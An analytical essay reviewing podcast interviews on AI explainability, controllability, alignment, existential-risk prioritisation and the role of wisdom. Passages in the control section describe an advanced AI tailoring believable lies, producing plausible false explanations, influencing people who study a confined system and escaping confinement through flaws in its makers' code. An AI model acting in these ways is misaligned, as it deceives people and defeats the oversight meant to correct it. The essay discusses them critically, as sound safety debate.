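In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) uses "unexplainability" to mean that some decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that uses 100 facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a loan. A list of all the facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. The bank may instead cite the one or two most important facts, but the others also contributed to the decision.

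Suppose, to simplify, that the network adds up points and approves a loan if the total is above zero. A high salary adds 6 points, a poor credit history subtracts 5, and the other 98 facts together subtract 2. The total is −1, so the bank refuses the loan, even though the two largest factors alone add up to +1 and would have led to approval.

Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant, and some information cannot be shortened without loss. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so at least one string of every length is incompressible. This is correct, but it does not show that the decisions people care about are incompressible. An explanation also does not need to reproduce the model. For example, "You would have got the loan with $5,000 more income" is short and can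 be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the model again with the higher figure.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what neural networks have learned, can be useful without meeting Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy. Partial successes cannot refute his claim, but they can change how much it matters that some of a network remains unexplained.

Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who was then president of the main professional association for AI, gave a good example in Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). His team trained a neural network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The network solved puzzles that needed 1,500 to 2,000 pushes, compared with about 100 for earlier planning programs. But it had not learned a general concept of a corner. A human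 player learns within a minute that a box in a corner is stuck there, but the network would push a box into any corner it had not seen in training. Selman's students refused to believe this until they saw the experiment. The case supports Yampolskiy's view that superhuman systems work in alien ways, but it also shows that people can discover something important about a system they cannot match.

The companion claim, incomprehensibility, is that some accurate explanations would be too complex for any human to understand. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing a forced checkmate in 12 moves, but a justification can be any length. Engineers could in principle turn a neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. Yampolskiy told Perry that human short-term memory holds about seven items, while a system may weigh a million variables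 at once. He conceded that notes and computers help, but not enough to make up the difference.

Selman found the prospect exciting. He described mathematical proofs with a billion steps that a computer can check in seconds. People can trust the result because they designed the program. This works because mathematicians can define a correct proof exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of a good decision about a loan or a country.

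Both men also warned about false explanations. Yampolskiy expected an advanced AI to be able to tailor believable lies to its listener. Selman thought a legal right to an explanation, which Europeans were discussing, would be easy to evade, because a system can produce a plausible reason that never mentions race or gender.

### The child and the parent

Perry's best objection was that an AI could be aligned with people who don't fully understand it, just as good parents serve their children's interests while explaining their decisions only roughly. Yampolskiy agreed that a superintelligence might act as an ideal adviser, but said that anyone who accepted the arrangement would have "surrendered control". He makes the same point about babies, who have far more capable people looking after them but are not in charge.

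Perry's example is about safety, while the reply is about control. The example holds if all that matters is that people fare well, but not if they also want to decide their own future. The comparison is also weak because a child cannot choose its parents or check that they are good, whereas humanity would have to choose an AI and check that it is good before handing over power, using only the rough explanations.

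### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy illustrates the choice with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- under explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway
- under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place
- under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop
- under delegated control, it waits for no order and stops at the gym, because it judges that the passenger needs exercise

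Yampolskiy argues that explicit control is unsafe and that delegated control is no control at all. The two kinds in between trade safety against control and guarantee neither. He adds the paradox that a system ordered to "Disobey!" cannot obey without disobeying. This proves that no system can follow every possible order, but it hardly matters, because people lose nothing they want when a machine fails to carry out a contradictory order. The car that pulls over safely seems to offer most passengers enough safety and control, and Yampolskiy's case against it depends on requiring that both be guaranteed.

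Perry asked whether "impossible" meant only that nobody could be 100% certain. Yampolskiy answered that if a system makes a billion decisions a minute and 99.9% of them are safe, it still makes a million unsafe ones every minute. He added that the loss of humanity would be permanent, unlike the theft of a credit card number, which an ordinary software company can replace.

The arithmetic is right, but few bad decisions are fatal, and people can notice and reverse many of them. The danger depends on the chance of a mistake that is both catastrophic and irreversible, which Yampolskiy did not estimate. He also holds that every security system eventually fails, and that if one has not, "just wait longer". No record of success could count against that claim as he states it. He ends with a milder practical conclusion, that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and calls for more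 safety research.

Yampolskiy quotes several people who doubt that control is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, though pessimistic about the outcome, objected that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design for a mind, so one counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano thought that early failures to solve alignment were weak evidence that nobody could. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who say the problem is solvable. That is fair if they want to build a superintelligence, but the claim that control is impossible still needs its own proof.

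Yampolskiy thought confining an AI was useful for short studies but was not a lasting solution either. Anyone who studies a confined AI receives information from it, and the AI may use that information to influence them. Perry suggested a one-way mirror, with a system that knows nothing about the outside world. Yampolskiy replied that the system could still learn about its makers from the flaws in their code, and compared this to players who have broken out of a Mario game into the operating system.

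### Whose values

Yampolskiy treats alignment as just one proposed route to safety and doubts it will work. He says that eight billion people don't agree on values, and that about half the voters are miserable after any election. He cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. People's values also change, and he is glad he no longer wants what he wanted at six. Even shared values might be unsafe, because most people behave well only by the moral standards of their own time and place.

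Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to values. Someone who loses at chess may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. The moves fit both explanations, so a machine can't infer what the player wanted without an assumption about how people make mistakes.

These difficulties are real for anyone who wants an AI to carry out the will of humanity in full. They matter less for a modest aim that nearly everyone shares, such as an AI that does not kill people or seize power. Countries still hold elections despite Arrow's theorem, and most people prefer them to the alternatives.

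Perry brought up iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to raise an AI's abilities in small steps, with earlier systems helping people keep each new one aligned. Yampolskiy was glad people were working on it but thought more steps meant more chances for error. For instance, if each step had a 99% chance of preserving alignment and nobody could repair a failure, the chance of preserving it through 100 steps would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. He also asked how a process could preserve something that nobody had managed to define.

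In 2019 he had proposed removing the need for agreement by giving each person a virtual world, convincing enough to pass for reality and run according to that person's values. People could visit one another or stay in the ordinary world.

Perry objected that a psychopath could fill such a world with suffering. Yampolskiy replied that its other inhabitants could be characters who feel nothing. Perry said this might frustrate a sadist, who wants real victims, and that the plan could stop people from ever converging on moral truth. Yampolskiy agreed it is true that suffering is bad, but thought most people cared more about food, sex and the temperature than about moral truth.

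The plan would settle many disputes about how to live, but not disputes about what other people may do in their own worlds. As Yampolskiy admitted, it also leaves a superintelligence in charge of the computers that run all the worlds. The plan therefore needs a solution to the control problem before it can begin.

### Selman's outlook

Selman shared many of these concerns and was much more cheerful. In the Future of Life Institute interview he set out benefits and dangers over several periods:

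| Period, from 2021 | Benefits | Dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Next 5 to 20 years | Household robots, less monotonous work, help in weighing the 10 or 20 criteria behind a policy | Lost jobs, income inequality, cyberattacks, deepfakes, autonomous weapons |
| 20 to 30 years | AGI, as specialised systems merge; discoveries in mathematics and science | A small group takes most of the world's resources |
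| 50 years and beyond | AI carries the human adventure into space | Autonomous weapons as destructive as nuclear ones, which might end humanity |

Selman thought existential risk from uncontrolled AI was real but expected more immediate problems to take most of people's attention. His example of misalignment was social media. A company shows a short video to a sample of users and spreads it if they keep watching. The method is simple statistics, yet it helped to spread false news because it optimized for only one objective. He feared that AI would become so profitable that companies would neglect alignment in the same way.

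Like Yampolskiy, Selman asked whose values an AI should follow, but he hoped that a superintelligence could understand every side of a moral dispute and help people find common ground. Yampolskiy would regard that as another way of handing over control, since a system able to persuade everyone could persuade them of something false. Selman was less worried partly because he doubted that a superintelligence would surpass people in everything. He expected it to outperform them at chess and mathematics, but thought it might have no special insight into income inequality.

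### Racing and sharing

Selman firmly denied that AI is a zero-sum game, in which one country can gain only what another loses. Better health care developed in China would help Americans, and vice versa. Perry replied that each country might still do better by racing. Suppose two countries gain 3 each if both share their work and 2 each if both keep it secret. If only one shares, it gains 1 and the other gains 4. This game is not zero-sum, because the total is largest when both share, but each country gains more by keeping its work secret, whatever the other does.

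Selman answered that scientists compete but still share their results, because they want to see what their colleagues find next. Perry asked why anybody would share an invention that made all later inventions by itself. Selman said that there would always be something new to discover, and that a dominant country would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Perry's argument was stronger, because sharing in science depends on scientists needing their colleagues again, and the threat of nuclear attack is a poor substitute for that need.

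Selman supported a treaty on autonomous weapons and the principle that a human should always make the decision to kill. He was unsure how to apply that principle to defensive systems that have a fraction of a second to react, and thought experts might have to judge each system separately. Like Javorsky, he saw talks on these weapons as practice for governing more powerful AI.

Selman and Yampolskiy differed most on what to do next. Yampolskiy suggested postponing some technologies, and asked whether anyone would have built nuclear weapons knowing they would ignite the atmosphere. He agreed with Perry, though, that stopping research altogether looked impossible. Selman ended by worrying that fear of the risks would keep people from developing AI that could help them.

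### Consciousness

Selman expected advanced AI to be conscious. He thought an intelligent system has to keep track of what it knows and does not know, and of what others know, including what they know about it, and that some form of consciousness would emerge from this kind of reflection. Perry answered that consciousness might exist without such reflection, since one can imagine a being that is aware of a green wall and has no idea of itself. If so, simple programs without any model of themselves might suffer, and people might run them in vast numbers, as they now farm animals. Selman accepted the possibility, and said his view that consciousness has a computational basis was a guess that still needed to be demonstrated.

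Selman's guess also raises a problem for Yampolskiy's virtual worlds. To be convincing company, the characters in them would have to keep track of what the owner knows, wants and believes about them. If Selman is right, characters that can do this well would probably be conscious, so the psychopath would have real victims.

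## Existential risk, wisdom and the long-term future

In four of the nine episodes, Perry and his guests discussed what humanity lacks if it is to survive its own technology. Tallinn thought it lacked intelligence and coordination. Bach blamed incentives. Berggruen and Prendergast blamed a shortage of wisdom, though they meant rather different things by it. Perry had explained in the January interview with Fihn why he thought the stakes were so high.

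### The value of a long future

Perry said that people tend to neglect improbable but enormous disasters, and that when prevention works, it is hard to show that it was needed. He endorsed Aguirre's expected-value method and added the longtermist premise that extinction would mean losing billions of years of future life as well as the people alive today. He therefore called the value at stake "almost infinite".

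Suppose disaster A has a 10% chance of killing 100 million people, and disaster B has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected losses are

A: 0.1 × 100 million = 10 million lives

B: 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives

and A deserves more money. But suppose humanity would otherwise last another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living for 100 years. Extinction would then also prevent 10^17 future lives. The expected loss from B rises to 10^13 lives, a million times the loss from A.

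The standard objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses dominate every choice. On these figures, even a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction is as bad as disaster A. Nobody can tell a chance of one in ten billion from one in a trillion, so almost any far-fetched story about the end of the world could justify spending a government's whole budget. If the loss were infinite, the slightest chance of it would outweigh every finite good. Philosophers call accepting such conclusions "fanaticism". Some avoid it by ignoring very small probabilities or capping the value of any outcome, but both rules also have odd consequences.

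Perry's case for spending money on nuclear risk doesn't depend on the distant future, because a 0.1% chance of extinction already means 8 million expected deaths among people alive today. The distant future matters much more for deciding which risk to prioritize.

### How Tallinn ranks the risks

In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), Tallinn ranked AI first among existential risks, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns" third. He left out nuclear war and climate change. He thought that even after a nuclear winter, thousands or millions of people would probably survive, enough to rebuild. He and Perry recalled the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that killing everyone is far more than 1% worse than killing 99% of people, because only extinction also prevents all future lives. Tallinn remembered the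 philosopher Toby Ord putting the existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 1% or less. (Ord's book *The Precipice* gives roughly one in a thousand for the next century.) Tallinn said climate change might be an existential risk, but probably not within 50 years, whereas AI could be one within 10.

Tallinn worried about synthetic biology because he considered people more dangerous designers than evolution, which cannot plan ahead and produces lethal organisms only by accident. He deferred to biologists, but had heard no strong argument that a pathogen able to kill everyone is impossible. This is weak support for ranking synthetic biology second. His other reason was urgency, since the research was already under way.

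Tallinn left third place on his list of risks open because the ideas of AI and synthetic biology are both less than a century old, so the next century may well add another danger. Perry doubted that a devastating technology could also be cheap and easy, since evolution would probably have produced it already. Tallinn replied that evolution never produced radio. He added that each invention makes others possible, as nobody could have built a quantum computer 200 years ago.

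Tallinn thought humanity had been lucky with nuclear weapons, because they turned out to be hard to make and unable to destroy the planet, and nobody knew either in the 1930s. Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere and found, as he remembered it, a threefold safety margin. Scientists later got an important calculation about thermonuclear yield wrong. This is another reason to distrust very small probabilities, because an estimate of one in a billion means little if the calculation behind it has a 1% chance of being wrong.

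Tallinn's strongest reason for putting AI first was that AI, if people get it right, can help them with every other risk, whereas solving synthetic biology would still leave the risk from AI. This assumes that people can get AI right. If Yampolskiy is correct that nobody can control a superintelligence, much of this advantage disappears, and the money might do more good spent on pandemics.

Tallinn suggested replacing the word "AI" with "automated non-human decision maker", and its adoption with "delegation", to make the danger easier to see. The first term also covers systems that only answer questions, because they still decide which result to put first. Managers know that delegated work can go wrong. Companies delegate to machines for the same reason they hire staff, to get more done than their competitors. Companies already harm outsiders, but people still make the main decisions, which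 limits the harm somewhat. Tallinn feared that competition would eventually remove those people and leave organisations run by systems that do not care about anyone.

### More intelligence, more coordination, more time

Tallinn described humanity as barely intelligent enough to build a superintelligence. An unaligned system is probably easier to build than an aligned one, so such a species will probably build the unaligned one first. Greater intelligence would widen the margin for error. Elon Musk hoped that a faster connection between brains and computers would help people keep up, but Tallinn thought the bigger problem was the speed of human thought, which he put at a million to a billion times slower than an AI's. An AI a million times faster would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. Only copying minds into computers and running them faster would close that gap, and Tallinn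 did not expect this to be possible before AI arrived.

On coordination, he pointed out that most international institutions are older than the internet. He had hopes for blockchains, which let strangers keep a common record without trusting anyone to maintain it. But a shared record can be false, and rivals can still race each other even when they agree on all the facts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn donates, uses a more modest coordination tool. Advisers score each applicant by how much good additional money would do, then debate their scores without having to agree. Donors read the debates and score the advisers. Software then simulates spending the money $1,000 at a time. At each step, it picks the adviser the donor values most at that point and assigns the $1,000 to that adviser's best remaining applicant. The advisers don't know how much they will control,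 so their scores have to make sense at any budget. This works well for people who already share a goal, unlike rivals in an arms race.

Tallinn also wanted more time for alignment research. He measured the remaining time in computation rather than years, because the people he knew who trained large models saw no diminishing returns from adding computing power. If AGI needs a fixed amount of computation, doubling the rate of supply halves the time left. He therefore wanted developers to resist the most immediate commercial and military uses. He preferred systems that work on biology or chemistry and have no model of people, since systems that predict what people think can also manipulate them. The industry has largely done the opposite, building chatbots that learn from human writing.

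Tallinn, who backed DeepMind before Google bought it, defended his investments by arguing that such companies would have found the money anyway. He said that a venture capital firm manages other people's money and has a legal duty to seek profit, while someone investing their own money can support a founder who turns down a lucrative but dangerous contract. He also joked that he invested to hang around in the companies' kitchens and talk about the dangers. The claim that they would have found other funding is weakest for a young company that few others will fund. Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* describes his stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic as "early foundational investments". If the money was foundational, it is harder to say that it made no difference to the pace of AI development.

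### The universe as computation

Bach and Aguirre also came to see coordination as the main obstacle, though the first half of the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021) is mostly about truth, mathematics and the nature of reality.

Digital physics is the idea that the universe can be described as a computation, in which a fixed rule turns each state into the next. A simple example is a cellular automaton made of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell becomes 1 at each step if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and 0 otherwise. The row 0001000 becomes 0010100, then 0100010, then 1010101, and on a wider row the pattern builds into nested triangles. Bach suspected that some automaton could generate our universe, though its rule might be much longer than the one the physicist Stephen Wolfram hopes to find.

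His argument is about infinity. Classical mathematics treats π as a finished number with infinitely many digits, but for Bach it is a procedure that gives as many digits as anyone has time to calculate. No machine could complete that procedure. He therefore concluded that the universe cannot depend on the completed number to get from one state to the next, and said that it "is made from integers."

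Aguirre objected that if the universe is digital, it "sure disguises it quite well". Physicists use continuous quantities everywhere, even in quantum mechanics, and nobody has found an obvious way to rewrite the fundamental theories without them. Bach answered that huge numbers of tiny parts behave almost as if they were continuous. For example, a circle might be a polygon. The perimeter divided by the diameter is 3 for a polygon with 6 sides and about 3.1410 for one with 96, so with enough sides no measurement would reveal the corners.

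That shows digital physics is compatible with what physicists observe, but not that it is true. Bach said the logician Kurt Gödel had shown that continuous mathematics runs into contradictions. Gödel's theorem actually says that any consistent system of rules that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some statements undecided. That applies to Bach's integers too. Bach also drew conclusions about what the universe can do from what an observer can calculate. He noticed the gap, and replied that nobody can talk coherently about a universe beyond computation, but this too is a limit on what people can say. When Perry asked what the theory changed in practice, Bach said it changed nothing, except that it helps physicists avoid certain mistakes.

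The disagreement about purpose had more bearing on the future. Living things stay organised by taking in ordered energy, such as sunlight, and giving off disordered heat. Bach called this harvesting "negentropy" and said that human thought exists to do it where simpler organisms cannot. Aguirre replied that plankton are very good at it and that outdoing them didn't excite him. He cared more about the layers of knowledge and culture that people build, and saw metabolism as a means to those. When Bach said that evolution aims at as much life as the planet can hold, Aguirre answered that "we don't have to listen to evolution." Bach agreed, but warned that those who ignore it may not last. Aguirre had the better of this exchange, because Bach's warning is a prediction about who survives and gives no reason to share evolution's aim.

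### Getting our act together

Both men were gloomy about sustainability. Bach compared humanity to a swarm of locusts, intelligent enough to see what it is doing but not to stop. Aguirre was more frustrated than pessimistic, because he saw no serious technical barrier to a good and lasting civilisation if people could "get our act together". Bach said this was the actual difficulty. Because everyone follows their own incentives, he saw little use in saying what would happen if everybody behaved better. He said somebody has to change everyone else's incentives with only one person's means. He thought this might take an "eco-fascist" world government, and wondered whether an AGI would impose one. He found the idea uncomfortable and did not expect a majority to want it.

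Aguirre's answer was solar power. Suppose coal power costs its buyer 5 cents a unit and does 3 cents of harm to others, while solar power costs 7 cents and harms nobody. Solar costs society less, 7 cents rather than 8, but buyers choose coal because it is cheaper for them. Once the price of solar falls to 4 cents, everyone switches, and no world government has to make them. This is a much more attractive way to change incentives, but it works only where somebody can make the safe option the cheap one. For advanced AI, the safe system would have to be as useful as the unsafe one and no slower to build.

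Perry then asked whether one AGI or many would be safer. Bach favoured several, because institutions decay when nothing can replace them. He suggested two competing versions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a clock that makes an institution expire. Death had limited the damage that Genghis Khan and Stalin could do, he said. (Perry raised the same worry about immortal rulers with Tallinn, who asked whether a society without ageing would choose to kill people when they reached 80.)

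Aguirre agreed that competition helps when somebody sets the rules, but not when the competitors are the most powerful things in existence. Rival AGIs would have a strong incentive to enhance themselves. Bach pointed out that the Cold War made both sides treat German workers better, and Aguirre replied that this was fine given that no nuclear war followed. The example has a serious weakness because it counts only the outcome in which everyone survived.

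Bach also saw no reason why a mind that could spread over a whole planet would tolerate rivals. Tallinn raised a more hopeful idea from Scott Alexander's short story "The Demiurge's Older Brother". A new superintelligence might reason that it is probably not the first in the universe, and so follow norms suited to a society of such minds. Those norms would protect people only if the norms covered creatures with nothing to offer in return.

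### Berggruen on power and ideas

Perry opened Future of Life Institute's *Nicolas Berggruen on the Dynamics of Power, Wisdom, and Ideas* (2021) with his usual theme of a race between power and wisdom. Berggruen, who co-founded a think tank to develop ideas for reforming political institutions, agreed that people invest far more in making technologies than in working out what those technologies will do. He described wisdom as "understanding and projection together", that is, grasping a problem and imagining how to act on it in the real world. He said wisdom also has an ethical side, though he thought its content differs between cultures.

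Berggruen considered ideas more powerful than technology. He said people still live by what Greek and Asian thinkers and the founders of religions taught two or three thousand years ago, even though technology has changed completely. The printing press mattered because it spread Martin Luther's ideas. Social networks likewise put an old idea, that each individual should have a voice, into practice for billions of people before anybody had thought through the political effects. Ideas change more slowly than technology, he said, because people are still "analog", and this matters more now that some tools are becoming agents. He compared AI systems to corporations, which seek to grow and survive. Changing ideas have restrained corporations in the past, so that a modern East India Company, for example, could not use slaves.

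This is a good example of wisdom catching up, but also of how long that can take. The wider claim is hard to test because nobody has a measure of wisdom to compare with the growth in computing power. Bad outcomes can also happen when people understand a problem perfectly well but have no incentive to solve it, as Bach argued, so not every bad outcome is a failure of wisdom.

Berggruen did offer an institutional proposal, universal basic capital. Each new company would place perhaps 20% of its shares in a fund that belongs to everyone. He preferred this to a universal basic income, which he called a handout, because owners share in future growth. If the scheme eventually covered companies worth $50 trillion in a country of 330 million people, the fund would hold $10 trillion, or about $30,000 a person. A 4% return would pay each person about $1,200 a year. That would be useful but far too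 little to live on, and Berggruen accepted that people might also need cash payments. According to the Berggruen Institute, he was still promoting the idea in August 2026, when Der Spiegel interviewed him about it.

Perry asked whether shares would give people any real power once machines did their work. Berggruen admitted that spreading the wealth does not determine who governs the technology. He said that voters in democracies could rein in the big technology companies but had not, while China's government had removed Jack Ma from Alibaba without asking voters. He wanted philosophers, officials and engineers from several cultures to think ahead together, but did not explain how their conclusions would bind a company or government that preferred to race ahead.

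### Why Perry included meditation

Prendergast meant something more personal by wisdom. He traced humanity's dangerous behaviour to egocentricity, the sense of being a separate self that has to defend itself and make up for its failings. In non-dual awareness, a person no longer feels a divide between the observing self and the world. Prendergast compared this to a wave that discovers it is made of ocean and goes on being a wave. This awareness differs from knowing that all things are connected, because a person can know that and still feel separate. As a first exercise, he asked listeners to notice where their attention seems to sit, usually behind the eyes, and then to turn to the awareness in which they notice it.

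In his introduction to the Future of Life Institute's release, Perry justified including it in a feed about existential risk by saying that we need "to debug ourselves in order to debug AI". He argued that an AI aligned with present human values would amplify the faults that create the danger. It must therefore be able to improve on those values, and people can judge whether it does this well only if they understand what real moral growth involves. Perry thought meditation and self-inquiry teach this, but conceded that technical and political work might be enough.

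The first half of the argument is sound, since copying today's values into a powerful system could preserve today's mistakes. The second half is weaker, because people have made large moral advances, such as the abolition of slavery, through argument, testimony and politics, without needing non-dual awareness. Perry compared agreement among experienced meditators to peer review in science, but scientists can check one another's instruments, while meditators can only report experiences that a teacher may have taught them to expect.

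Prendergast said it was hard to draw a direct link to existential risk and that he knew little about AI. He doubted that AI could have the wisdom he was describing, whereas Perry thought that anything possible in human consciousness was possible in a machine. Prendergast expected people who had changed to carry their values into companies and public life. He was unsure whether this would be enough, but thought the effects could only be positive. Perry added that emotional maturity has to accompany the awakening. He had already mentioned the sexual and financial abuse that can occur in spiritual communities without it.

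### Changing people or changing incentives

Perry put the idea to Bach in April and asked whether non-dual awareness could help people coordinate. Bach did not dismiss the experience, since he too regards the self as a model that the brain constructs, and thinks people can learn to see how. But he sees non-duality as a stance that people take when they recognise that their interests are the same, and thinks it breaks down when they compete, for instance for the same partner. People usually first experience it in a protected setting without such conflicts. The problems that worried Tallinn, such as arms races, arise where interests conflict.

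Berggruen thought someone else would have built a Facebook if Mark Zuckerberg had not. If so, a wiser Zuckerberg who declined to build it would have changed little. Tallinn observed that companies promote people who suit their incentives, so leaders who did not found their company tend to be the ones most committed to profit. A wiser population would therefore not necessarily have wiser decision-makers.

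Personal character matters more where one person has real discretion and no rival is ready to step in. Petrov's doubt about a missile warning is the best example. Perry made a similar point when he told Fihn that the aggression of nuclear leaders was an "almost spiritual problem". Tallinn trusted founders more than hired executives to accept lower profits, and found that AI researchers were often more worried than their bosses. He thought friendships between researchers in rival countries would be easier to build than treaties, and might later make treaties possible.

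Tallinn cited the environmental movement as an example of success, which made it much harder for companies to profit openly from pollution. Perry wondered whether public disapproval could do the same for harmful algorithms. Tallinn was unsure how similar the two cases were, and for the moment preferred to persuade people inside the companies. The environmental movement began with people who had changed their minds, but it succeeded largely because they won laws, which, unlike meditation or conversations in a company's kitchen, also bind people who remain unpersuaded.
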